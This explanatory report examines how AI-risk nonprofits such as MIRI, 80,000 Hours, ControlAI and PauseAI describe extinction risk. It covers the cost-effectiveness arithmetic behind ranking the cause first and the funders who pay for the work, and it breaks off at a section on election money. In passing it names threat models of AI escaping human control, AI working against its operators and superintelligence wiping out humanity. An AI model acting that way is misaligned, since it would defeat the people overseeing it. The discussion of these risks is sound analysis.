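# AI Risk as the Most Important Issue: Advocacy Claims and Funding Incentives

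## Which organisations call AI risk the most important problem, and in what words?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe because people lose control of it, someone misuses it, or it gives a few people extreme power. A small number of nonprofit organisations warn the public and governments about this risk. Some call it the most pressing problem in the world, and some expect advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments step in. Critics reply that these organisations depend on grants and benefit when the danger sounds urgent.

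That accusation is as much about what the organisations say as about money, so their wording comes first. It varies more than the critics' summary or the campaigners' own headlines suggest.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The second half covers futures in which people survive but never again run their own affairs. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, similarly refers to extinction or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity".

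Most of the warnings concern systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would compete with people at almost every mental task, while superintelligence would far surpass them in everything of strategic importance, from science to war.

An advocacy organisation tries to change public opinion, policy or people's choice of career. A research group only tries to find things out, and an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic builds AI systems and sells access to them. Most of the nonprofits here do both research and advocacy. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, calls itself a "research and field-building nonprofit" (field-building means training and equipping more researchers) and lists advocating for safety standards as part of its mission. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, describes its work as research and public outreach.

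Others are plainly campaign groups. ControlAI's staff draft bills, make videos and lobby politicians, according to its *About Us* page. In the United States the group has 501(c)(4) status, a tax category that allows far more lobbying than ordinary charities can do. PauseAI is a volunteer network that organises protests and wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

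80,000 Hours came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar or hour. Effective altruists routinely compare causes, which most charities avoid. A cancer charity, for example, seldom explains why cancer matters more than malaria. Readers come to 80,000 Hours for priority claims, meaning statements that one problem ranks first or among the first of all problems.

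In this report, framing means choosing which features of an issue to stress, and so how serious, urgent or blameworthy it appears. For example, PauseAI's *FAQ* reports that AI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at about 14% on average, with a median of 5%. PauseAI then asks readers whether they would board a plane that its engineers gave a 14% chance of crashing. A 5% chance would be just as faithful to the survey, and still nobody would board the plane, but it would sound less alarming.

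### A priority alongside others

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is the best-known sentence in the field and one of the mildest. The 22-word statement declares that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The list of signatories opens with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and includes the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatures on the day of release, and the count has since passed 700.

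The sentence gives no probability or date. It calls for "a" global priority, not "the" global priority, and lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three. This is why such a wide range of people could sign it. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief, all signed without having to rank their own causes below AI.

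The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its May statement to 22 words. The preamble explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement would help and would also show how many experts shared the concern. Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a longer letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of the most advanced systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign that letter and complained that it lacked "technical nuance". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the 22-word statement hardly had more. The statement also committed its signatories to less, because it asked for attention to the risk rather than for companies to stop work.

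The 22-word statement placed extinction risk from AI alongside nuclear war as a priority, but did not claim that the two dangers were equal in size. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day, described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the text presented the signatories as establishing extinction from AI as "one of the world's most important problems". ControlAI's home page now opens with the claim that top experts consider the extinction risk from AI "on par with nuclear war". Some experts do think so, but signing the statement did not commit anyone to that view.

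The Center for AI Safety has mostly stayed close to its original formula. On its *About us* page, it describes AI risk as a global priority "ranking alongside pandemics and nuclear war". Its home page, in a version from late 2026, has no ranking, only the aim of reducing "societal-scale risks".

PauseAI does not rank causes in its FAQ either, which is a little surprising for a protest movement. The stated aim is to mitigate the risks of AI "including the risk of human extinction", with no word on whether that matters more than poverty or the climate. The volunteers give the range of estimates among AI safety researchers as 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%, and then warn the reader about it: people who go into safety work are likely to be those who already believed in the danger. They add that researchers who build AI probably lean the other way. An organisation bent on alarm at any price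 would have left that paragraph out. (The text is old in places. One answer concerns GPT-4, a model from 2023, which PauseAI did not consider an existential threat.)

PauseAI's spokespeople use stronger language at protests. An announcement about a London protest quoted Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, as saying, "We think this is the most important issue of our age" (PauseAI, 2026).

### A top priority, and the top priority

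The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, works on several dangers and avoids ranking them in writing. *Our mission* states that how people develop and use technology in general "will be the most important factor" in the future of life. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists nuclear weapons and biotechnology as the two other focus areas "that we consider most pressing". *Our Position on AI* (2024) calls superintelligence an existential threat, but that does not rank it above the other dangers.

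Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, goes further in an endorsement on ControlAI's home page. He writes of humanity's greatest threats, "None is more urgent than uncontrolled AI." Strictly read, this allows for other threats to be equally urgent, but few readers will take it that way.

The institute also gives numbers more readily than rankings. On its AI page, it says that more than half of AI experts believe there is a one-in-ten chance that the technology will cause human extinction. This is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's median of 5%, which means that at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less. The two figures may come from different surveys or differently worded questions, but visitors to either website can't easily tell. The higher number is the one that gets repeated. PauseAI's own 2026 announcement includes a quotation saying that "most experts" put the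 chance of extinction at between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence.

80,000 Hours makes the plainest priority claim, calling the challenges of advanced AI "the most pressing problems facing humanity today". Its ranked list, *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, begins with the danger that powerful AI systems escape human control, then the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power, and then catastrophic pandemics. War between great powers comes lower, followed by factory farming, the suffering of wild animals and cheaply preventable disease. Climate change is last on the main list.

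"Pressing" has a technical meaning here that much public argument misses. The most pressing problem is the one on which one more person or dollar would do the most good, and it need not be the largest. The ranking depends on a problem's size, the chance of making progress on it, and its neglectedness, which is how few people and how little money already go to it relative to its size. A huge problem with a million people working on it can therefore rank below a smaller one with a thousand. The ranking also changes as people move between problems, and 80,000 Hours notes that if everyone followed its advice, the list "would need to be totally different". So a claim that sounds like "AI is worse than climate change" means something closer to "the next graduate will achieve more on AI than on climate change".

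80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the exact order of its list is wrong in at least some ways, and allows that global health might come first under other values. It also discloses that it decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AGI and no longer actively investigates problems unconnected with AI. Much of the list below the top therefore relies on its staff's earlier conclusions rather than current research, and would be slow to reflect any improvement since then in the case for malaria work or animal welfare.

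ControlAI calls the race to AGI "Humanity's Greatest Threat" in the full title of *The Race to AGI*, but the text does not compare the race with other threats. It argues that superintelligent systems "would by default wipe out humanity as collateral damage", much as builders destroy an ants' nest. ControlAI uses weaker wording elsewhere. On its home page it writes that superintelligence "could" cause extinction, and on its *About Us* page that attempts to build it, if they succeed, "would risk" extinction. Critics and defenders can therefore both quote ControlAI's own pages when they argue over whether it overstates its case.

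### Extinction as the expected outcome

MIRI makes a different kind of claim. It opens its home page by asserting that human extinction is the "default consequence" of creating superintelligence, and calls there for an enforced worldwide moratorium. In *The Problem*, a longer statement of the argument, MIRI says its research leadership would put the likelihood of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response.

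*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, brought this view to a general audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, write that if anyone builds superintelligence, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They add that they "are not exaggerating for effect".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attaches two easily overlooked conditions to its prediction of extinction: that somebody builds a superintelligence, and that the builders use techniques and understanding "remotely like" those of the present. It also says the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and governments can still prevent it. The 90% figure that gets repeated is conditional in the same way. A reader who accepts it, but thinks governments have an even chance of stopping the work in time and that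 the danger would then be negligible, arrives at about a 45% chance of extinction overall.

People overstate a claim when they assert more probability, severity or urgency than their evidence supports, and they can do this sincerely. Yudkowsky and Soares's disclaimer is only about their motives, so it doesn't settle whether they overstate the risk.

MIRI barely ranks AI against other causes. It comes closest in its description of itself, where it claims to have been among the first to see superintelligence as "the most important" event of the century, and a potentially catastrophic one. It puts the chance of extinction above 90%, which may make a ranking unnecessary. The order of the organisations depends on whether their statements are compared on priority or probability. 80,000 Hours makes the most explicit claim about priority, though it qualifies the claim with "could". MIRI gives by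 far the highest probability of extinction among the organisations covered here.

MIRI is more certain than most of the field. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had been helping to decide on AI grants, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that he asked MIRI why it deserved money more than its better-connected rivals did. By his account, MIRI answered "moral clarity". He adds that most people in AI safety, himself included, are "uncertain and confused". This is one person's joking recollection, but it does show MIRI giving its certainty as a reason to fund it, though not that MIRI became certain in order to get funding.

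### What changed between 2023 and 2026

MIRI's language has changed the most, though much of the change came before 2023. Its founders started it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but changed course within a few years. An older, undated MIRI FAQ describes the mission as ensuring that such AI "has a positive impact". In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the institute shifted much of its effort from research to public communication.

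Two versions of a short MIRI briefing show the later change. In the first heading of MIRI (2024), superintelligence poses "an imminent risk of human extinction". In MIRI's later *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, extinction has gone from a risk to the "default consequence". But the claims about timing became slightly weaker. The heading no longer includes "imminent", the "uncertain" timeline became "highly uncertain", and MIRI, which had declined to rule out superintelligence within a year or two, now would not be surprised to see it in two or five years.

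The Future of Life Institute's demands have grown stricter. In a March 2023 letter that drew about 32,000 signatures, the institute asked for a six-month pause. By May 2024 it wanted a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years. In 2025 it called for an outright prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and strong public support for it, a call that drew more than 134,000 signatures. Yet the institute's next major text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, leads with concerns closer to ordinary politics, namely companies replacing people and power concentrating in unaccountable institutions.

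The Center for AI Safety did not change its 22-word statement on AI risk. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has used stronger language elsewhere. ControlAI's home page quotes him as saying, "We seriously risk human extinction by building superintelligence."

According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, risks from AI have held first place since 2016, though on the list itself they share the top rank with pandemics over that period. The ranking predates ChatGPT by about six years, so the surge of public attention that followed ChatGPT cannot explain it. Until the 2025 revision, the organisation's AI heading mostly covered AI systems with goals of their own. The revision added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, gave more space to speculative problems such as the moral status of digital minds, and folded nuclear weapons into the entry on great power conflict.

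## How do they argue that AI risk ranks first?

80,000 Hours has gone furthest in explaining how it ranks one problem above another. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* says that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, first devised the method, and that 80,000 Hours then developed it with researchers at Oxford. Coefficient Giving has also been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, according to a footnote in the organization's *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. In 2016 Open Philanthropy used the method's three criteria to justify making AI a major priority for its own grants, writing in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that the cause had "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability".

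### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Nobody can directly measure how much good one extra dollar or worker would do for a problem like AI risk, so 80,000 Hours splits the question into three parts. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that would go away if the effort devoted to it doubled. Neglectedness becomes the percentage by which one extra dollar raises that effort. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes the three terms out in words. Multiplied together, they give:

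good done per extra dollar =
(good done ÷ % of problem solved)
× (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources)
× (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The two middle quantities each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra dollar. The equation is therefore true by definition, and whether a problem ranks first depends on the numbers people put in. According to *Effective Altruism*, a blog post explaining the method, very few people try to solve the equation.

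Suppose a problem has a budget of $10 million a year, and doubling it would solve 1% of the problem. An extra $100,000 raises the budget by 1% and so solves about 0.01% of the problem. The same $100,000 would do about a hundredth as much good if it went to an equally large and equally solvable problem with a budget of $1 billion.

The same reasoning can rank malaria above cancer. Cancer causes about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer is about three times as large a problem. But if cancer already gets more than three times as much funding, and the two are equally solvable, an extra dollar does more good against malaria. Ageing is a larger problem than either, since it underlies almost two thirds of ill health, and few institutes work on it directly. But it may not rank first, because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about.

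80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times more, then adds up the scores. It treats a gap of four points between two problems as reasonably solid and a gap of three or less as a close call. It also warns that a motivated person could change a problem's score by redefining the problem. For instance, "combating malaria" will score higher than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health.

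### How AI reached the top

80,000 Hours did not start with AI. In 2009 its founders were comparing charities in rich countries with charities for the world's poorest people. They moved on to factory farming, and then to dangers that could affect all future generations. AI appeared on the organisation's blog in 2013, and its first published list, in 2014, put global catastrophic risks third. AI went to the top in 2016, the year a program from Google DeepMind beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The scores from that year made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated of ten areas, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. (80,000 Hours itself doubts that the real differences between problems are as large as its scores suggest.)

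Wiblin's 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours shows the reasoning most clearly. It gave AI risk 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. These scores were based on rough guesses that the chance of a serious catastrophe within a century was 1% to 10%, that fewer than 100 people and about $10 million a year were devoted to preventing it, and that doubling this effort would reduce the risk by around 1%.

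The field has since grown a great deal. Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) estimated that about 300 people worked on the problem, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,500, and that spending had reached $50 million in 2020. A 2025 count found 1,100 people. 80,000 Hours put the number at "a few thousand" in February 2026, reasoning that the count had left out organisations that don't call their work AI safety. The career guide gives a narrower figure of about 1,000 people working on alignment and control, that is, on getting AI systems to act as intended and limiting the damage if they don't.

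80,000 Hours called its 2025 decision to concentrate on AI a bet. It argued that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier, and that there was a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms had settled. One commenter replied that if such AI really were five years away, the world would also need its nuclear and pandemic specialists at their best, whether or not they believed the forecast. 80,000 Hours agreed that this work mattered and accepted that the causes it was leaving would become more neglected. By its own method, an additional person working on those causes would then be more valuable.

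### Counting future generations

One way to argue that AI risk ranks first is to count people who have not been born. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second is only about 1% worse for people alive now, but far worse if future people count, because civilisation could recover from the first. Todd's deliberately simple calculation assumes one generation per century for 100 million years, which gives a million future generations.

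The number of possible future people is so large that it outweighs nearly everything else. If a million generations are at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about as much as saving everyone alive today. Anyone who accepts this will rank almost any credible extinction risk above malaria, and will hardly care whether its probability is 10% or 0.1%. That difference matters a lot when choosing between AI and an engineered pandemic, though, because both threaten the same future. AI ranks first only if it is more likely than the other risks to end in permanent disaster, or if extra effort would achieve more against it.

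Critics often complain that this argument multiplies an enormous number by a tiny, made-up probability. 80,000 Hours replies that the probability isn't tiny, and that preparing for AI to transform the world rapidly would make sense even if the chance were only 10%. Wiblin compares it to insuring a house against fire. This is a fair answer about the catastrophe itself, but the chance that one more person prevents it is much smaller. On Wiblin's figures, doubling the field would have taken about 100 more people and lowered the risk by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points, so each of them would have had between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Some people would gladly devote a career to those odds if the benefit were large enough, but not everyone would.

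People also disagree about what they owe to the future. Todd asks readers to imagine a child who steps on broken glass that somebody dropped in a forest a century earlier. Most people agree that the delay does not excuse whoever dropped it. But that child exists and gets hurt, whereas extinction would prevent future children from existing. A reader can care about the child and still doubt that people who are never born have lost anything.

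The scores don't settle this kind of disagreement either. On its scale, 80,000 Hours gives 14 points both to ending extreme poverty and to lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It admits that it doesn't fully explain these exchange rates and that they depend heavily on a person's values. Someone who gives great weight to animal suffering might start with factory farming, which kills around a trillion animals a year by Todd's figure and attracts about $400 million in philanthropy.

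### Counting only people alive now

One can put AI first without counting future generations. The world has about 8 billion people, so lowering the chance that all of them die by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average across possible outcomes. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, was sceptical about prioritising the far future when 80,000 Hours advised him, but concluded that AGI was a real danger to people today.

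80,000 Hours writes of reducing the risk "by 1%", but its figure of 80 million lives is correct only if the risk falls by a full percentage point. Wiblin used 1% to mean a hundredth of the existing risk. If the risk is 10%, that reduction is a tenth of a percentage point, or 8 million lives.

The table below applies Wiblin's 1% to three estimates of the risk. The assumed cost of doubling the effort is $1 billion, 80,000 Hours' upper estimate of yearly spending on alignment and control. The two lower risk estimates come from a 2022 forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours cites. Its participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events.

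| Estimate of the risk | Lives saved by removing 1% of it | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within 100 years (Hilton) | 8 million | $125 |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts) | 2.4 million | about $420 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | about 300,000 | about $3,300 |

For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell has identified charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. Reducing AI risk would cost far less per life saved if the risk is 10% or 3%, and about the same at the superforecasters' figure. So a person can be far less worried than 80,000 Hours, care only about people alive now, and still find work on AI risk competitive with some of the best health charities.

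However, this result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the field had to sustain the doubled spending for ten years to get the same benefit, every cost in the table would be ten times higher, and only the top row would still beat GiveWell's charities. The top row is also generous, because Hilton's 10% includes catastrophes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. On the other hand, 80,000 Hours expects that both groups in the tournament would give higher figures today because AI has advanced so much since 2022.

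The case based on the present generation is much stronger if dangerous AI is close. A catastrophe in 2095 would kill few people now alive, because most would already have died of something else. For someone counting a million generations, a delay of seventy years makes almost no difference to the size of the loss.

### Would more effort help?

Every row of the table relies on the guess that doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk. 80,000 Hours says that solvability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score, because scoring it means predicting the results of work nobody has done yet. Hilton called AI risk "moderately tractable" and said that assessments varied enormously. The 2026 career guide concedes that progress is much harder to recognise here than in global health, and that people in the field disagree radically about what to do.

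Their disagreement affects the ranking because the value of funding safety research depends on how hard the problem is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can make superintelligence safe with anything like present methods. If they are right, an extra dollar for safety research buys very little, although a dollar spent campaigning for a halt might buy a lot. Many people at AI companies expect to deal with the problem in the normal course of building their systems, and if they are right, outside money also adds little. Research grants do the most good if the problem can be solved with them but not without them. According to 80,000 Hours, most people in AI safety are betting that this is the case. Someone who is more worried about AI than 80,000 Hours is can therefore see less value in another research grant.

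Extra effort could also make things worse. Wiblin warned in 2017 that work on AI strategy could easily do more harm than good, for example by convincing governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals and so encouraging an arms race. The solvability scale has no negative scores for harmful work. Its lowest score is zero, for work that would solve 0.01% of the problem.

### What happens when the money arrives

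People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of the budget does about the same amount of good. If yearly spending is S, the total good done is k × ln(S), where k is a constant that depends on scale and solvability. The next dollar then does k ÷ S of good, which is inversely proportional to current spending.

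Suppose one funder raises its yearly commitments to AI risk from $168 million to $1 billion. If no one else funds the field, the value of the next dollar falls to 168 ÷ 1,000 of what it was, or about a sixth. If other funders spend a steady $200 million throughout, the total rises from $368 million to $1.2 billion, and the next dollar is worth a little under a third as much as before. The field as a whole does more good than it did, but the case for adding another dollar is weaker unless there is reason to revise scale or solvability upward.

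An organisation that raises money by pointing out how little its cause receives therefore weakens that argument whenever it succeeds. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI risk has become less neglected. On its scale, when a problem's funding grows from $10 million a year to $1 billion, its neglectedness score falls from 8 points to 4, which represents a hundredfold drop. If nothing else had changed, AI's lead over global health would have shrunk from more than a thousandfold in 2016 to more than tenfold now, which could be a close call by 80,000 Hours' own rule.

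In the 2017 profile, Wiblin reported a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, when the whole field spent about $9 million a year. AI risk may therefore have been the best cause for a talented graduate to work on, but not the best one for a donor to fund.

A higher estimate of the danger can offset only part of the loss. Someone who put the risk at 10% would have to raise it to 60% to offset a sixfold fall in the value of the next dollar. MIRI's leaders already put the chance of extinction above 90% without a strong policy response, so they have almost no room to go higher. Estimates of solvability have more room to rise, because 1% per doubling was low to begin with. Researchers can now experiment on powerful systems that did not exist in 2017, and 80,000 Hours says that many concrete projects seem likely to help at least a little.

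80,000 Hours has also begun to recommend less crowded problems within AI. Only tens of people work directly on preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, and only a handful work on how to treat AI systems that might be conscious. This applies the method consistently, but 80,000 Hours itself warns about defining problems narrowly. A fair comparison would also divide pandemics and global health into their most promising parts.

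Defenders can also point to the gap between spending on AI development and spending on safety. In 2017 Wiblin estimated that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI as on making it safe, and *Summary of 80k’s AI problem profile* later gave a ratio of about 1,000. The formula counts only the money devoted to solving a problem, so spending on AI development can affect the result only through the other two factors. This spending probably increases the danger, but it may also make each safety dollar less likely to be enough.

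The defenders' most important answer is that the danger has moved closer. The formula has no term for time, but time could matter a lot. If AGI were thirty years away, spending $168 million a year would total about $5 billion before it arrived, about the same as spending $1 billion a year if it were five years away. If only the total effort before AGI arrives matters, the next dollar is worth as much as it was before the budget grew.

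The strength of this argument depends on how soon AGI is forecast to arrive. According to the career guide, the median estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell from 50 years in 2020 to five. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, but it was still 2047. 80,000 Hours' own wording has also varied. The January copy of its list in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) described AGI as possibly arriving "as soon as 2030", but by March 80,000 Hours was writing that it might arrive "within the next decade". If AGI is fifteen years away rather than five, $1 billion a year adds up to $15 billion, and the next dollar is worth only a third as much as it was before the budget grew.

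## Who pays these organisations, how much, and on what terms?

Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that first devised 80,000 Hours' ranking method, is raising its yearly commitments to AI risk from $168 million to about $1 billion. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), though much of that went to malaria, farm animals and other causes unrelated to AI.

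### Coefficient Giving's billion

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation.

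Money committed in one year can be spent over several. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their operators, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three. This may be why Coefficient's figures for 2026 don't quite add up. The Next Web reported that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, put its giving for the year at $2 billion across all causes, with about half going to global health charities. The remaining $1 billion or so can't cover more than $1 billion for AI, over $150 million for biosecurity, and the farm animal work, unless Berger was counting differently or the plans grew after he spoke.

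In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, but a later recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, forecast about $1 billion from Good Ventures, plus money from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises. Coefficient says it is hurrying partly because it believes transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money.

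Few people make the funding decisions. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. First, an investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short case for going further. A fuller investigation follows, usually lasting one to three months and taking about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator's manager and senior leaders then decide whether to approve the grant conditionally. Next, the foundation or charity that holds the money does its own legal checks and formally approves the grant. After payment, the investigator may check on progress.

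The formal approval almost never changes the result. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have received their money, and most of the rest were cancelled or postponed at the grantee's request. Coefficient has since made the earlier stages faster too. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for one institute 12 days after first speaking to its founder. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster approval is useful if the danger is close, but it gives sceptical colleagues less time to object.

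### The other funders

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An anonymous newsletter essay, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, puts the fund's grants at $150 million since 2019. For each round, the fund recruits several recommenders, who estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional amount of money. Software combines their estimates into a proposed split of the donors' money. The fund designed this system so that one enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded without convincing all the others, which should help unusual applicants.

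The Future of Life Institute has an endowment, so it can operate without raising new funds each year. Most of the endowment came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum. The institute decides how to divide the money between its own campaigns and grants to others. It therefore has less reason than most groups to worry about what donors think.

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, mostly pays academics. It invites research proposals and picks among them, much as a government science agency would. Its AI safety programme began in 2025 with about $10 million, which is small compared with Coefficient's grants.

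The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but this covers much more than AI risk. The Next Web notes that the foundation hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead work on using AI to prevent disease. Anthropic's planned public benefit fund may become another large donor. The company has said it will give the fund 5% of its shares, perhaps worth $70 billion, according to Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

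### A total of $2.879 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of these organisations, estimated their funding at $2.879 billion in October 2026. Fortune (2025) had reported Weiss-Blatt's earlier figure of more than $1 billion, from a small group of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Critics use such totals as evidence of a well-financed campaign.

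Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals varied greatly depending on what they included. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, she explains that two summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, more than doubling the first. Her later total of $2.879 billion is a little over $1.3 billion higher than the larger of these. Coefficient's commitments for 2025 and its forecast for 2026 would be enough to account for the whole increase.

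The October total includes transfers between organisations and projections of future giving, so it does not measure money spent. Suppose a donor puts $100 million into an endowment, the endowment grants $10 million to a smaller fund, and the fund passes all of it to a laboratory. The transfers add up to $120 million, but the laboratory has $10 million to spend and the other $90 million is still in the endowment.

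How much this matters depends on the kind of transfer. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's donors, warns that the same money can appear in more than one of its rows, for example when Coefficient pays BlueDot, a training organisation that the digest also lists as a funder. The digest considers the effect on the overall picture small. That is plausible for ordinary grants passed from one fund to another, but a $665 million endowment is different because it is meant to fund work over many years. Counting the whole gift as one year's spending would overstate that year's total.

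In October 2026, part of Coefficient's billion was still only planned, and some of the money it had already committed will pay salaries in 2028. The total also doesn't separate grants by purpose, so a grant for testing whether AI models can help build biological weapons counts the same as one for a campaign video.

According to a New York Post story excerpted on Bubbles, the Bull Moose Project arrived at larger totals, with $5.9 billion already spent by a network centred on Coefficient and another $37.8 billion pledged. Coefficient has directed only about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, so it is hard to see how $5.9 billion could have gone to AI risk. The pledge figure is identical to an estimate in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* of what Anthropic's seven co-founders would give if they donated 80% of their wealth. The co-founders have named no recipients, and the value of their shares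 could fall.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy totalled $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Coefficient was seeking more donors, so it had a reason to choose a comparison that made AI funding look small. Even so, its figures imply that the field received roughly $450 million to $750 million in 2024, before the surge of 2026.

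### Research, lobbying and the press

Most of the money traceable to a named project pays for research and training. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $157 million in more than 200 grants for technical safety, up from $46 million the year before. None of the large grants in its 2026 update goes to MIRI, ControlAI or PauseAI, which use some of the most alarming language. A late 2024 post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, reported that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, considered most "agent foundations" work below its standard for funding. MIRI pioneered this highly theoretical style of research.

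Research and advocacy are hard to separate, though. The Center for AI Safety does both, and it got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. A grant for its research also helps pay for the office and the staff who publicise its statements. Coefficient funds policy groups directly, and some of its funding partners can pay for projects that involve lobbying. Its public figures for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" do not show how much of the money goes to advocacy.

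Journalism gets much smaller sums. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has close ties to the AI safety movement, has promised to spend $10 million before 2028 on AI coverage by newsrooms and other reporting projects (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). That is far more than the $500,000 it planned, in an earlier funding appeal, to give newsrooms in a 2026 pilot. It also places early-career reporters at major news outlets for nine months, with stipends of up to $50,000.

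The Tarbell Center's donors include Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. The same funder may therefore support both an organisation that warns about AI and the article that quotes it. The Tarbell Center promises editorial independence and says it chooses whom to fund on merit. It also turns down anonymous donations above $10,000, according to a fundraising page for the Tarbell Center. Those rules let readers find out who paid, but they can't stop Tarbell from favouring reporters who already think the subject is important, which is close to the programme's purpose.

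AI companies fund journalism too. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft pledged $10 million for local newsrooms, half of it in credits for using AI products, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Newsrooms can't use those credits to pay reporters' salaries.

### Election money

Private foundations may not fund political campaigns in the United States, but individuals can give to candidates or to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

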